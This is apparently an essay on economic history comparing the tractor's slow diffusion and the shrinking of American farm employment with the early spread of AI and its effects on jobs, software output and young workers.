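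The first gasoline tractors were huge too, because their designers copied the steam plows. Olmstead and Rhode describe the Bull of 1913 as the first truly small and agile tractor, and Henry Ford's Fordson of 1917 as the first mass-produced one. According to the newsletter essay, the Fordson weighed a few thousand pounds and cost less than $1,000. Production rose from about 6,000 in 1918 to 99,000 in 1926, and by 1923 the Fordson had 77 percent of the American market.

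Tractors were still not very good when they first became cheap. Roy Bainer, an early buyer who became a leading agricultural engineer, remembered that before air filters improved, his tractors lost power and needed valve repairs within a year. General-purpose tractors like the Farmall rose from 38 percent of tractor sales in 1935 to 85 percent in 1940.

American farms had about a million tractors in 1929 and more than 4.5 million in 1960, though growth slowed during the Depression. Tractor use varied widely by region. In 1940, 45 percent of farms in the western Midwest had a tractor, compared with under 4 percent in Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi. By 1959 the shares were 88 and 47 percent.

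Economists often measure how long a new technology takes to go from 10 to 90 percent of its eventual use. Manuelli and Seshadri, in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, cite a study of 265 innovations, most of which took between 15 and 30 years. Tractors took slightly longer, going from 10.8 percent of the pulling power on American farms in 1920 to more than 90 percent in the early 1950s. The share of farms with a tractor rose even more slowly, reaching only 81 percent by 1969, probably in part because some farmers hired a contractor instead of buying a tractor.

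The tractor also explains less of the fall in farm jobs than one might expect. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 it was saving at least 3.44 billion hours of work a year compared with horses. At 2,000 hours per worker, that is about 1.72 million workers, or 27 percent of the fall in farm employment since 1910. The estimate is cautious because it leaves out labor saved at harvest after 1944, even though the new combines, corn pickers and hay balers worked best with a tractor.

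### Why farmers waited

Adjusted for inflation, tractors cost about as much in the 1920s as in the 1940s and 1950s. If price were all that mattered, farmers would have bought them as eagerly in the 1920s as they did after World War II. Some economic historians concluded that farmers had been too slow to buy them. Sally Clarke found that in 1929, for every Corn Belt farmer who owned a tractor, there was another who should have bought one but hadn't.

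Manuelli and Seshadri think most farmers were right to wait before buying a tractor. They estimate that the average tractor more than doubled in quality between 1919 and 1955, based on the prices, sales and features of almost every model built in that period. Wages also mattered, because farming with horses took more labor. Real farm wages hardly changed between 1910 and 1930, fell by half in the next four years, and doubled between 1940 and 1950.

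Some invented figures show why wages matter so much. Suppose farming with horses takes 1,000 hours of labor a year plus $100 for feed and other costs, while farming with a tractor takes 400 hours plus $250 for fuel, repairs and the machine.

| Hourly wage | Yearly cost with horses | Yearly cost with a tractor |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | $300 | $330 |
| 40 cents | $500 | $410 |

A farmer who keeps his horses when labor costs 20 cents and buys a tractor when labor costs 40 cents chooses the cheaper method both times, even though the price of the tractor stays the same.

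To test this explanation, Manuelli and Seshadri built a model in which farmers choose the most profitable combination of tractors, horses, labor and land each year, with no trouble borrowing and nothing to learn. Given the actual prices, wages and interest rates, the model reproduces the slow start and later surge in tractors, and follows the fall in farm employment fairly well. With wages held at their 1910 level, it predicts about 30 percent too few tractors in the late 1950s. With tractor quality held at its 1910 level, it predicts far too few in every decade. These two experiments suggest that quality mattered at least as much as wages, although Manuelli and Seshadri call wages the more important cause.

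The model fits well partly because Manuelli and Seshadri chose some of its settings to match the number of tractors relative to farm output in 1910 and 1960, so only the years in between test it. In the model, the number of horses also falls too quickly after 1940. The model's success without credit problems doesn't prove that real farmers could borrow easily, but it does show that ordinary cost-cutting could produce most of the delay without any reluctance on the farmers' part.

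If so, a technology can spread slowly for decades and then quickly once it improves or wages rise. Some farm technologies spread quickly from the start. Hybrid corn, which needed no expensive new machine, took only 4 to 12 years to go from 10 to 90 percent adoption.

### The pace of the decline

Between 1930 and 1960, as tractors came into general use, farming fell from about 20 percent of American employment to 6 percent, according to the newsletter essay:

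(20 − 6) ÷ 30 = 0.47 percentage points a year

Lebergott's figures give almost the same result, 0.45 points. But farming's share had fallen faster in the thirty years before that. Some rows of the table are approximate because it combines different series, the estimates by Weiss, Lebergott and the Bureau of Labor Statistics given at the start.

| Period | Average yearly fall in farming's share of workers | Average yearly change in number of farm workers |
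|---|---|---|
| 1800–1860 | 0.31 points | +83,000 |
| 1860–1900 | 0.39 points | +135,000 |
| 1900–1930 | 0.62 points | −37,000 |
| 1930–1960 | 0.45 points | −153,000 |
| 1960–2000 | 0.16 points | −88,000 |

From 1900 to 1930, the share of workers in farming fell mainly because other kinds of work were growing. The number of farm workers dropped by only about a tenth. From 1930 to 1960, the share fell more slowly, but farm workers were at greater risk of losing their work because farm jobs disappeared four times as fast.

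The number of farm workers fell by 43 percent between 1930 and 1960, from 10.6 million to 6.0 million. If careers last forty years and workers' ages are evenly spread, three quarters of the people farming in 1930 would have retired by 1960. Retirement alone could therefore have accounted for the whole decline and left room for more than three million newcomers, though in practice many people did leave farming in mid-career.

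Other countries moved off the land at very different speeds. The next table comes from the 2009 working paper version of Alvarez-Cuadrado and Poschke's study. The last column gives the yearly fall in farming's share of workers as a percentage of that share, so a drop from 50 percent to 49 percent counts as 2 percent.

| Country | Period | Yearly fall in points | Yearly fall as a percentage of the share |
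|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 1820–1910 | 0.14 | 0.4% |
| United Kingdom | 1820–1900 | 0.29 | 1.5% |
| United States | 1820–1999 | 0.38 | 1.9% |
| Japan | 1960–1990 | 0.84 | 4.9% |
| South Korea | 1965–2005 | 1.28 | 4.8% |

At these rates, farming's share of employment halves about every 47 years in Britain and every 14 years in South Korea. South Korea's share fell by about 51 percentage points in four decades, so someone who started work in 1965 could have seen most of the change before retiring. Britain's average rate of decline is low partly because the country was already far into its move off the land by 1800.

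Countries that started later generally moved off the land faster, probably because they could adopt methods others had already developed. The Economist cites a finding by the economist Robert Gordon that, since 1300, income per person in the world's most advanced economy has never grown by more than about 2.5 percent a year. Countries that grew faster were catching up with the leader. AI is being developed in the most advanced economies, so this record is a reason to expect slow change, though AI could be the first exception.

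Rapid change doesn't always hurt workers. In the mid-twentieth century, the share of American jobs shifting between industries or occupations was at times more than twice today's. The Economist points out that many people remember those years for rising wages and growing opportunity.

### Whether machines pushed workers out or wages drew them away

Push (machines replacing farm workers) and pull (better pay elsewhere) both lower farming's share of employment. In Alvarez-Cuadrado and Poschke's model both also raise wages, so the two economists use prices to tell them apart. Food should become cheaper relative to manufactured goods if better tractors and seed are the main cause, and more expensive if better factories are.

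In the United States, manufactured goods became steadily cheaper relative to food until 1918. The relative price then fluctuated until the end of the Second World War, after which food became cheaper relative to manufactured goods. Direct estimates of productivity show a similar pattern. From 1820 to 1948, productivity grew about one percentage point a year faster outside farming than on farms. From 1948 to 2002, it grew slightly faster on farms, at 1.7 percent a year compared with 1.4 percent elsewhere.

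Relative prices are better evidence of pull than of push. When farms and factories improve equally, Engel's law shifts demand toward manufactured goods and raises their relative price. A fall in that price is therefore a clear sign of pull, but a small rise could come from either pull or push. The method also assumes that countries trade little. A tariff on grain or a farm subsidy can change relative prices without any change in technology, which makes the results for nineteenth-century Britain hard to interpret.

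Alvarez-Cuadrado and Poschke found that push dominated only from 1960 on. Neither push nor pull clearly dominated in the four decades after 1920, when American farmers adopted the tractor. In the published version of their study, they also found that pull mattered more in countries at an early stage of the transition. Japan and South Korea fit this pattern. Large numbers of people were still leaving farms in both countries after 1960, while the relative price of manufactured goods fell by 2.4 percent a year in Japan and 3.3 percent in South Korea, a strong sign of pull.

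Manuelli and Seshadri treat machines replacing muscle as an important push off the land, but their explanation for the timing depends on wages, which their model takes as given. Higher factory wages in the 1940s drew men off farms and made tractors worth buying for the farmers who stayed. If a hired man left for a shipyard and the farmer then bought a tractor to replace him, someone who later counted tractors and farmhands could easily conclude that the tractor had pushed him out. Olmstead and Rhode report that one of the tractor's main attractions was that it let farmers finish work on time without relying on hired help.

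The timing of departures also supports the view that jobs elsewhere drew people off farms. In *Business Cycle during Structural Change* (2019), Storesletten, Zhao and Zilibotti found that in countries with large, shrinking farm sectors, people leave farming faster in booms and more slowly in recessions. If machines were mainly forcing them out, a shortage of other jobs would be less likely to slow their departure.

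Farm workers were more likely to leave farming when other employers were hiring. By contrast, almost all of the routine jobs (repetitive office and factory work) that America has lost disappeared during downturns, according to The Economist, so routine workers tended to lose their jobs when few employers were hiring.

### How much of the change came from the young

A farm workforce can shrink because farmers take other jobs or because their children never start farming. Economists estimate how much each contributes by following cohorts (people born in the same years) from one census to the next.

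Suppose a country has two equally large groups of workers, and 60 percent of the older group and 40 percent of the younger group farm, for an average of 50 percent. Twenty years later, the older group has retired and a new group of the same size has replaced it. Farming's share has fallen to 28 percent in the original younger group and is 20 percent in the new group, so the average is 24 percent, a fall of 26 points. People leaving farming during their careers account for 6 of those points. The replacement of retiring workers by new ones accounts for the other 20, or 77 percent of the fall.

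The real American figure is close to that. In a chapter of *Essays on Economic Growth and Structural Transformation* (Vindas Quesada, 2019), Alberto Vindas Quesada, Bart Hobijn and Todd Schoellman used American censuses from 1870 to 2010 and found that differences between cohorts account for 71 percent of the change in farming's share. The figure was 66 percent in a sample of 59 other countries.

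Employment changes in other sectors depended less on new workers. In the United States, differences between cohorts account for only 36 percent of the changes in manufacturing's share of employment and 41 percent of those in services. The rest took place within cohorts, as people moved between sectors during their working lives. The move out of farming was therefore an unusually gentle reorganization of work.

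Most people who changed sectors were young. *Structural Transformation by Cohort* (Schoellman and Hobijn, 2017), an earlier version of the research covering 47 countries, found that half of the movement within cohorts happened by age 30 and most of it by age 40. If the same was true of American farming, moves by people over 30 made up only about 15 percent of the whole shift, though that could still be a very large number of people.

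Porzio, Rossi and Santangelo (2021), in *The Human Side of Structural Transformation*, studied men aged 25 to 59 in 52 countries and attributed a smaller share of the decline, 56 percent, to new cohorts. The figure fell to about 40 percent when they allowed for the greater difficulty older workers have in changing sectors.

The two estimates measure different things. The 56 percent includes any change that came from the younger generation, such as when a farmer of fifty stays because nobody in town will hire him, while his son takes a factory job. The 40 percent is an attempt to isolate the effect of differences in the younger generation itself. Porzio and colleagues think the main difference was education. An additional year of average schooling in a cohort was associated with about 10 percent less farm employment. In Mozambique, the war of independence from 1964 to 1975 disrupted schools,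 and the children affected were more likely to farm as adults than the earlier trend would suggest.

However, Porzio and colleagues attribute only about a fifth of the move out of farming to growth in education and skills. As educated workers move into other sectors, they push down wages there and make farming more attractive, and the estimate accounts for this.

Countries also differed in who moved. In Brazil, people in every cohort left farming in large numbers as they got older. In Indonesia, cohorts did not consistently leave farming over time, and farming shrank because younger people were less likely to take it up.

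None of these studies follows individuals. If a thousand people leave farms and a thousand others of the same age start farming, their cohort's share doesn't change. Immigration also affects the American figures. A man who arrived from Poland at 25 and took a job in a steel mill lowered his cohort's farm share without anyone leaving an American farm. The figures show how far farming relied on new generations, but not how many farmers lost their livelihoods.

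### When the change comes in mid-career

A technology that spreads within ten years gives an occupation much less time to shrink through workers retiring and new workers choosing other occupations. Suppose that AI eliminates half of the jobs in an occupation where careers last forty years and workers' ages are evenly spread. Over thirty years, retirement could more than cover the loss. Over ten years, only a quarter of the workers would retire, so even if employers hired nobody new, another quarter would have to leave in mid-career. Over five years, the share who would have to leave in mid-career rises to three eighths.

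Mid-career moves are harder because they require retraining. Vindas Quesada and his coauthors built a model in which people choose a sector when they start work and must pay to retrain if they switch later. The model matched career patterns in the census only if the cost of retraining rose with age. But these costs also made the modeled economy change faster, because young people who knew that switching would be expensive chose growing industries from the start. This more than made up for the older people who stayed put.

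That result holds only if young people see the change coming. When the researchers made the shift toward services speed up unexpectedly, more workers moved into services, and wages there fell for the next few decades. This most reduced the career earnings of older people already in services, who had never needed to change jobs. Wages in farming and manufacturing were also lower than they would have been, but only later.

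By 1920, farming's share of employment had been falling for more than a century, so a farm child choosing an occupation had good reason to expect that farming would keep shrinking. Someone who started training as an accountant in 2005 had no comparable warning about AI.

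## How fast AI is spreading, and what it has done to jobs so far

Tractors could do most of a horse's work years before most American farms had one, and farm jobs kept disappearing for decades afterward. AI is improving much faster than tractors did, and people began using it sooner. Its effect on total employment is still too small to detect, though young people in some occupations seem to be finding fewer jobs.

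### AI that helps to build AI

AI companies now use their own models to do a growing share of their research, whereas a Fordson tractor could not help design a later tractor such as the Farmall. The *Technical primer* published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) on November 30, 2026, reports that AI agents at these companies write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas, although people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

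METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure how much AI's own research work speeds up progress at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's finding that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as over the previous year and a half, and that AI's research work probably accounts for most of the increase. The plausible range is about 1.3 to 3 times the old speed. Ten years of progress would take five years at twice the old speed, and between a little over three and almost eight across the range.

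Other evidence is harder to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between tasks with easily checked answers, where AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers firmly rejected the results. In economics, a system Furman built wrote a 65-page paper from a short prompt in about six hours, and he judged it not good enough for a mid-level journal, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

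Even so, AI does part of the work of improving itself, which tractors never did. That is a good reason not to forecast AI's abilities from the pace at which tractors improved, but a weaker reason to expect a bank or a hospital to change how it works as fast as AI improves.

### Who uses AI, and what counts as use

The Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of American businesses every two weeks. Between 17 and 20 percent of businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The trade publication TechInformed puts the share at just over 21 percent for the second quarter of 2026.

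These percentages depend on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services", and it now asks about "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A furniture maker whose bookkeeper drafts letters with a chatbot could have answered no to the old question but should answer yes to the new one. Growth rates that span the change are therefore unreliable. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that adoption grew by 68 percent in the year to September 2025, measured using the old question.

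Surveys of workers give much higher figures for AI use than surveys of firms, partly because large firms are more likely to use it. The table also draws on *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper.

| Measure | Date | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI in any business function | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
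| The same, weighted by number of employees | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| Workers who use generative AI for their jobs | November 2025 | 41% | Allen |
| Firms that use AI in any business function | Second quarter of 2026 | Just over 21% | TechInformed |

The 32 percent is the share of employees who work at a firm that uses AI, whether or not they use it themselves, so it should be higher than the share of workers who use AI. Instead it is lower. The surveys cover somewhat different people, but many employees probably use AI at firms whose managers told the Census Bureau that the firm doesn't.

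Less than four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, 21 percent of American firms were using AI. Tractors spread far more slowly, and only 23 percent of farms had one in 1940. But a farmer with a tractor had made a large purchase and usually changed how he farmed, while a business counts as using AI if it did so for anything in the previous two weeks. Newport interviewed small business owners who used AI heavily and found that they were mostly building quick tools to simplify parts of their operations. He compares these tools to programs he wrote in a high school summer job to manage timesheets and track inventory, none of which put anyone out of work.

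### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known study of AI's effect on employment, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, uses records from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at ADP's client firms, through June 2026. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could automate, divided the occupations into fifths, and compared what happened to workers of different ages.

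Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Dividing one by the other gives the study's headline result:

0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81

Employment of young people in exposed occupations is 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in other occupations. About half of the gap comes from growth in those other occupations, so it does not mean that AI eliminated 19 percent of young people's jobs in exposed ones. The gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at the firms rose by about 6 percent.

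Employers widened the gap mostly by hiring fewer young people. They didn't lay off many more, and they changed base pay much less than headcount. To find out whether AI was replacing workers or complementing them, the researchers used data on what people ask Claude to do. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users tend to hand Claude whole tasks, but was flat or rising in those where users tend to work with it.

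Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to show that AI caused the decline. The gap shrinks when they account for how much education each occupation requires. Exposed and less exposed occupations also diverged before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys than in the ADP data. The sample overrepresents large firms and leaves out firms that opened after January 2021 or closed before June 2026. Results were similar when they let firms enter and leave the sample, but ADP's clients may not be typical of new businesses.

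The timing also makes it hard to attribute the decline to AI. A review by SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, cites other research that finds less hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT came out in late November of that year, so it can't explain a decline that was already under way. Rising interest rates could, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. It also persists when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations. AI probably explains some of the gap, particularly its recent growth, but nobody has established how much.

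A fall in entry-level hiring could be the first sign of a general substitute for labor, like the early drop in horse breeding. But it would also happen if AI replaced only the kind of work beginners do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at knowledge people can write down, which new graduates have learned at college, and less good at what people learn from years on the job.

### Where the employment studies disagree

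Two studies from the autumn of 2026 support the finding about young workers. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), a commentary from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, reports that unemployment has risen more since late 2022 in occupations more exposed to AI, especially among the young. People in those occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, though they are not losing their jobs any faster.

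*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, covers new college graduates. For those most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13 percent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

By contrast, Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found that unemployment among recent graduates did not jump in summer 2026 compared with earlier summers. They used the government's monthly household survey for June, July and August, when many graduates were looking for their first job. Unemployment among recent graduates also did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate did not rise significantly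 in 2026 either.

The conflict is smaller than it looks, because Fairlie and Wu's main comparison averages over all recent graduates, including nurses and teachers. If a quarter of graduates have highly exposed majors and only their employment falls, by 5 points, employment of all graduates falls by just 1.25 points, which a household survey could easily miss. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a café still counts as employed, even though her earnings have fallen.

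The Budget Lab at Yale tracks how the whole workforce divides among occupations, to see whether this mix changes as AI spreads. Its researchers found no discernible disruption in the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release, according to Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025). In an analysis dated October 14, 2026, they found no link between AI use and employment or unemployment, EconoTimes reports.

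This is good evidence against large-scale displacement so far, but it doesn't rule out harm to a small group. If young workers in exposed occupations make up 3 percent of the workforce, a 19 percent shortfall in their jobs is less than 0.6 percent of total employment. Yale's result is harder to reconcile with Kaymak's, since both concern unemployment. They may differ because Kaymak ranks occupations by what AI can do, while the Yale researchers rely on measures of how much people use it.

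Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* calls the evidence inconclusive and considers it premature to say that AI has harmed particular groups. It is reasonable to be cautious about whether AI is the cause, but there is less reason to doubt that some groups are doing worse, since the pattern now appears in payroll records, unemployment data and the earnings of new graduates.

### From more code to finished software

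Programmers adopted AI early and use it heavily, so their work is a good place to look for large productivity gains. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its developers to use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are approved sets of code changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is based on records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

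The company reached its target after ten months. Pull requests per developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labeled about 90 percent of them as AI-authored. To estimate AI's contribution, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with the output of coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed. They estimated that starting to use AI raised output by about 12 percent, and that the level of use developers had reached by April 2026 raised it by 46 percent. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once, and the data aren't enough to tell how much of it came from AI.

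People still had to check the code. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by automating reviews. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes afterward, which suggests that quality didn't collapse, though this measure misses many kinds of defects.

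In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table shows their estimates of the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

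| Stage of production | Output after adopting AI tools, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at each stage because people still do much of the later work. Demirer and colleagues summarize this with an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is zero if the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, and they estimate it at 0.25. As an example, suppose that code and human review matter equally for producing finished software, and set both to 1 at the start. With an elasticity of 0.25, the standard formula is:

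output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the amount of code while keeping review the same raises output to 1.21 times its original level. Even an unlimited amount of code raises it to only 1.26 times, because review limits the total gain, as the slow step does in Amdahl's law.

Customers have gained even less. Developers have released more new apps since mid-2025, with sharp increases in Apple's store and the Chrome Web Store. But Demirer and colleagues examined four marketplaces and found that total use of new apps during their first three months had not risen in any of them. More of the apps failed to attract even a modest audience. They may be poor, or people may need more time to find them.

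The slow steps protect some jobs because employers still need people to do them. But these steps also delay the cheaper products and higher demand that George counts on to create new jobs. The slow steps are not permanent, as the software company showed when it turned over much of its reviewing to AI.

### Deming's comparison with steam power

In *What steam power and generative AI have in common*, the economist David Deming concluded that generative AI, like steam power in farming, was promising but too expensive and unreliable to transform office work without further inventions. He wrote that ChatGPT and similar tools made people about 20 to 25 percent more productive at a range of office tasks, while output per hour on American farms rose by about 300 percent between 1930 and 1960. He asked whether there was any job in which ChatGPT could match that increase by making a competent professional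 four times as productive.

Comparing the percentages is slightly unfair to AI, because the 300 percent gain on farms took thirty years. That is 4.7 percent a year, and at that rate farms needed almost five years to become 25 percent more productive. An office that gained 25 percent in a year or two would be improving faster than farms did with the tractor. But Deming notes that the gains from ChatGPT apply to particular tasks, so the gain for a whole job would be smaller.

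He was writing about chatbots, and some of the inventions he was waiting for have since arrived, including agents that can edit files, run a program, find the error and try again. In a study by He and colleagues, the heaviest quarter of users produced about three times as many pull requests nine months after they adopted AI. That is not far from Deming's factor of four, though the most productive developers may have used AI more. Cost has not held the company back, even though its monthly spending on its main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. That is still little compared with a programmer's salary.

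Deming's view of what AI can do is therefore out of date, at least for programming. His view of how much AI had changed the final product has held up better, since the 30 percent rise in releases is only slightly larger than the gains he described.

### The case for slow diffusion

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to arrive slowly even if its abilities improve quickly. They argued this in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal, but slowly. Companies have to reorganize work around a new technology, and they may take decades to trust it where mistakes can be deadly.

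In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues, now including Bommasani, restated the argument but conceded more about AI's potential. They call AI transformative and expect rapid progress to continue, but they still think the speed of human and organizational change will set the pace. Their main example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials take years. They think such delays can be shortened, and want researchers to work out how to test drugs faster. They also consider some resistance harmful, such as opposition to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

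AI could spread faster than the tractor did because software needs no new machinery. An office worker can start using AI in minutes and usually gets the next model without buying any equipment, while a farmer who bought a tractor was stuck with it when a better one came out. About 9 percent of American firms used AI in the middle of 2025, as measured by the Census Bureau's old survey question. If AI spread at the pace of hybrid corn, which took 4 to 12 years, it would reach 90 percent of firms between 2029 and 2037. At the tractor's pace, it would get there in the late 2050s.

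The reply is convincing about access, which explains why so many workers already use AI, but less convincing about reorganization. The company in He and colleagues' study had enthusiastic managers, no limits on spending and nothing to install in a field or factory. It still took ten months to double its count of code changes, and it had to rebuild its review system to do so. The gain from adopting AI was 44 percent in code collections created since 2022 but only about 12 percent in older ones, too small to distinguish from zero. Most businesses are more like the older collections, because they already have established ways of working.

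Better AI might do some of the reorganizing itself. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) accepts that his framework could fail if self-improving AI causes a sudden break with the past. But he thinks no single laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work. A model that could run a hospital's billing department would still need access to the records, permission to act on them and someone to answer for its mistakes. Hospitals might take months or decades to arrange all that, depending partly on how much money they would save.

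## What happened to displaced farm workers in the United States

Slow adoption of a technology gives workers time to leave a shrinking occupation, but they also need other jobs to move into. American farm workers could find other jobs fairly easily in the 1920s and very easily in the 1940s, but hardly at all for most of the 1930s. Those who suffered most owned no land, and many of them were Black Southerners. Machines replaced some of their work. People also lost their livelihoods because of falling crop prices, a federal farm program and racial discrimination, in some places years before the machines came.

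### The farm crisis between the wars

World War I cut Europe's harvests and pushed up crop prices, and many American farmers borrowed to expand. When European farms recovered, prices fell but the debts remained. *Agricultural Crises and Government Responses Between the World Wars* (Fishback, 2022) describes the same boom and bust in other countries far from the battlefields, such as Canada and Argentina.

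The Depression made things much worse. The figures in the table come from *Sectoral Imbalances and Long Run Crises* (Delli Gatti, Gallegati and colleagues, 2012). Net income is what farmers had left after expenses, including hired workers' wages.

| Year | Gross farm income (billions) | Net farm income (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1919 | $17.9 | $9.6 |
| 1929 | $13.9 | $6.3 |
| 1932 | $6.4 | $1.9 |
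| 1937 | $11.4 | $5.7 |

Farmers produced slightly more in 1932 than in 1929, so the whole loss came from lower prices. The prices they received fell by 56 percent over those three years, while the prices they paid fell by only 32 percent:

0.44 ÷ 0.68 = 0.65

A farmer who sold the same harvest could therefore buy 35 percent less with the money. His mortgage payments had not fallen at all.

Mechanization had helped to create the surplus. Cars, trucks and tractors had replaced horses and mules, which freed about 23 million acres of farmland for other uses. But mechanization can't explain the sudden drop in prices in 1930. *Farm Product Prices, Redistribution, and the Early U.S. Great Depression* (Hausman, Rhode and Wieland, 2021) shows that prices fell most for crops that Americans sold abroad. Between 1929 and 1930, the average price of cotton fell by 31 percent and that of wheat by 22 percent,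 while the price of corn, which hardly anyone exported, fell by 11 percent. Cotton had the largest drop of the three even though Southern farmers used few machines to grow it and still plowed with mules and picked the crop by hand.

Some of the damage was also reversible. In the spring of 1933 President Roosevelt let the dollar fall against other currencies, which immediately raised the price of exported crops. Industrial production rose by 57 percent between March and July. *Recovery from the Great Depression* (Hausman, Rhode and Wieland, 2017) found that car sales grew faster in the states and counties that grew export crops, especially where farmers were deep in debt. Farmers had as many tractors in July as in March, so their recovery must have come from better prices.

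### Whether trapped farm workers deepened the Depression

Delli Gatti and his coauthors, who include the Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz, argue that rising farm productivity caused the Depression because farm workers could not leave for other jobs.

Their argument starts from an economy in which people can move. Suppose output per farm worker doubles while factories stay the same. Food prices then fall by half, so farm workers can still buy the same amount of factory goods, and everyone can buy more food. Some farm workers move to better-paid factory jobs, so the economy as a whole grows richer.

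If they can't move, the extra food reaches customers who don't want much more of it. Suppose farmers grow 10 percent more and have to cut prices by 20 percent to sell it all. Their income changes by a factor of:

1.10 × 0.80 = 0.88

Farmers have become more productive, and they earn 12 percent less. They then buy fewer factory goods, so factories lay people off. The laid-off workers spend less on food, and a farmer who might have looked for a job in town finds none.

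Migration figures support the claim that farmers were trapped. The share of Americans living on farms fell by 5 percentage points in the 1920s, to 24.8 percent in 1929, but by only 1.4 points in the following decade. Farmers had put nearly everything they owned into land, buildings and equipment that they could no longer sell for a decent price. Many couldn't afford to move. At the worst of the Great Depression, one American worker in four was unemployed.

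Delli Gatti and colleagues argue that cheaper food reduced total spending, even if city families gained about as much as farmers lost, because farmers cut their spending by more than city families raised theirs. For example, if lower food prices shift $100 from farmers to city households, and farmers spend $90 less while city households spend $60 more, total spending falls by $30. Farmers had to cut back at once because few banks would lend to them, while city families could wait to see whether food stayed cheap before spending more.

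Hausman and colleagues found evidence for this reply in car sales. Between mid-1929 and mid-1930, car sales fell by an extra 5.5 percentage points in states where the share of the population living on farms was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between states). They estimate that falling farm prices account for at least 10 to 30 percent of the decline in national output in the first year of the Depression.

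But they reject the idea that falling farm prices started the slump. Industrial production peaked in July 1929. By their monthly index, farm prices fell only 2 percent over the rest of that year, then more than 20 percent by September 1930. Delli Gatti and colleagues date a steep fall in farm prices to August 1929, which doesn't fit this index. The slump seems to have brought farm prices down, and poorer farmers then made the slump worse.

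In *Not guilty?*, Federico (2005) disputes the claim that farmers had been producing too much. By most measures, American farm prices in the late 1920s were about as high, relative to other prices, as they had been before the First World War. World stocks of wheat averaged 14.7 percent of a year's harvest between 1922 and 1928, compared with 17.6 percent between 1890 and 1913. Farm debt ruined many rural banks, but he calls the link between their failures and the Depression "tenuous at best".

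The claim that farm productivity caused the Depression is therefore weak. There is much better evidence that, whatever caused it, farm workers had no other jobs to move to once it began, and that their poverty made other people poorer too.

Delli Gatti and colleagues credit World War II with freeing workers trapped in farming. A net 6.4 million people left farms between 1942 and 1944, once the armed forces and war factories needed them, and the GI Bill later paid for veterans' training. The researchers argue that if the war had only boosted spending temporarily, the Depression would have returned in 1945. This argument isn't conclusive, because Americans also ended the war with large savings to spend.

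### How a farm subsidy removed tenants

The Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933 paid farmers to plant less in order to raise prices. In the cotton South, the people who farmed the land often did not own it. A sharecropper's family worked a plot with the landlord's mules and tools and usually kept half the crop. A share tenant supplied some of his own equipment and kept more.

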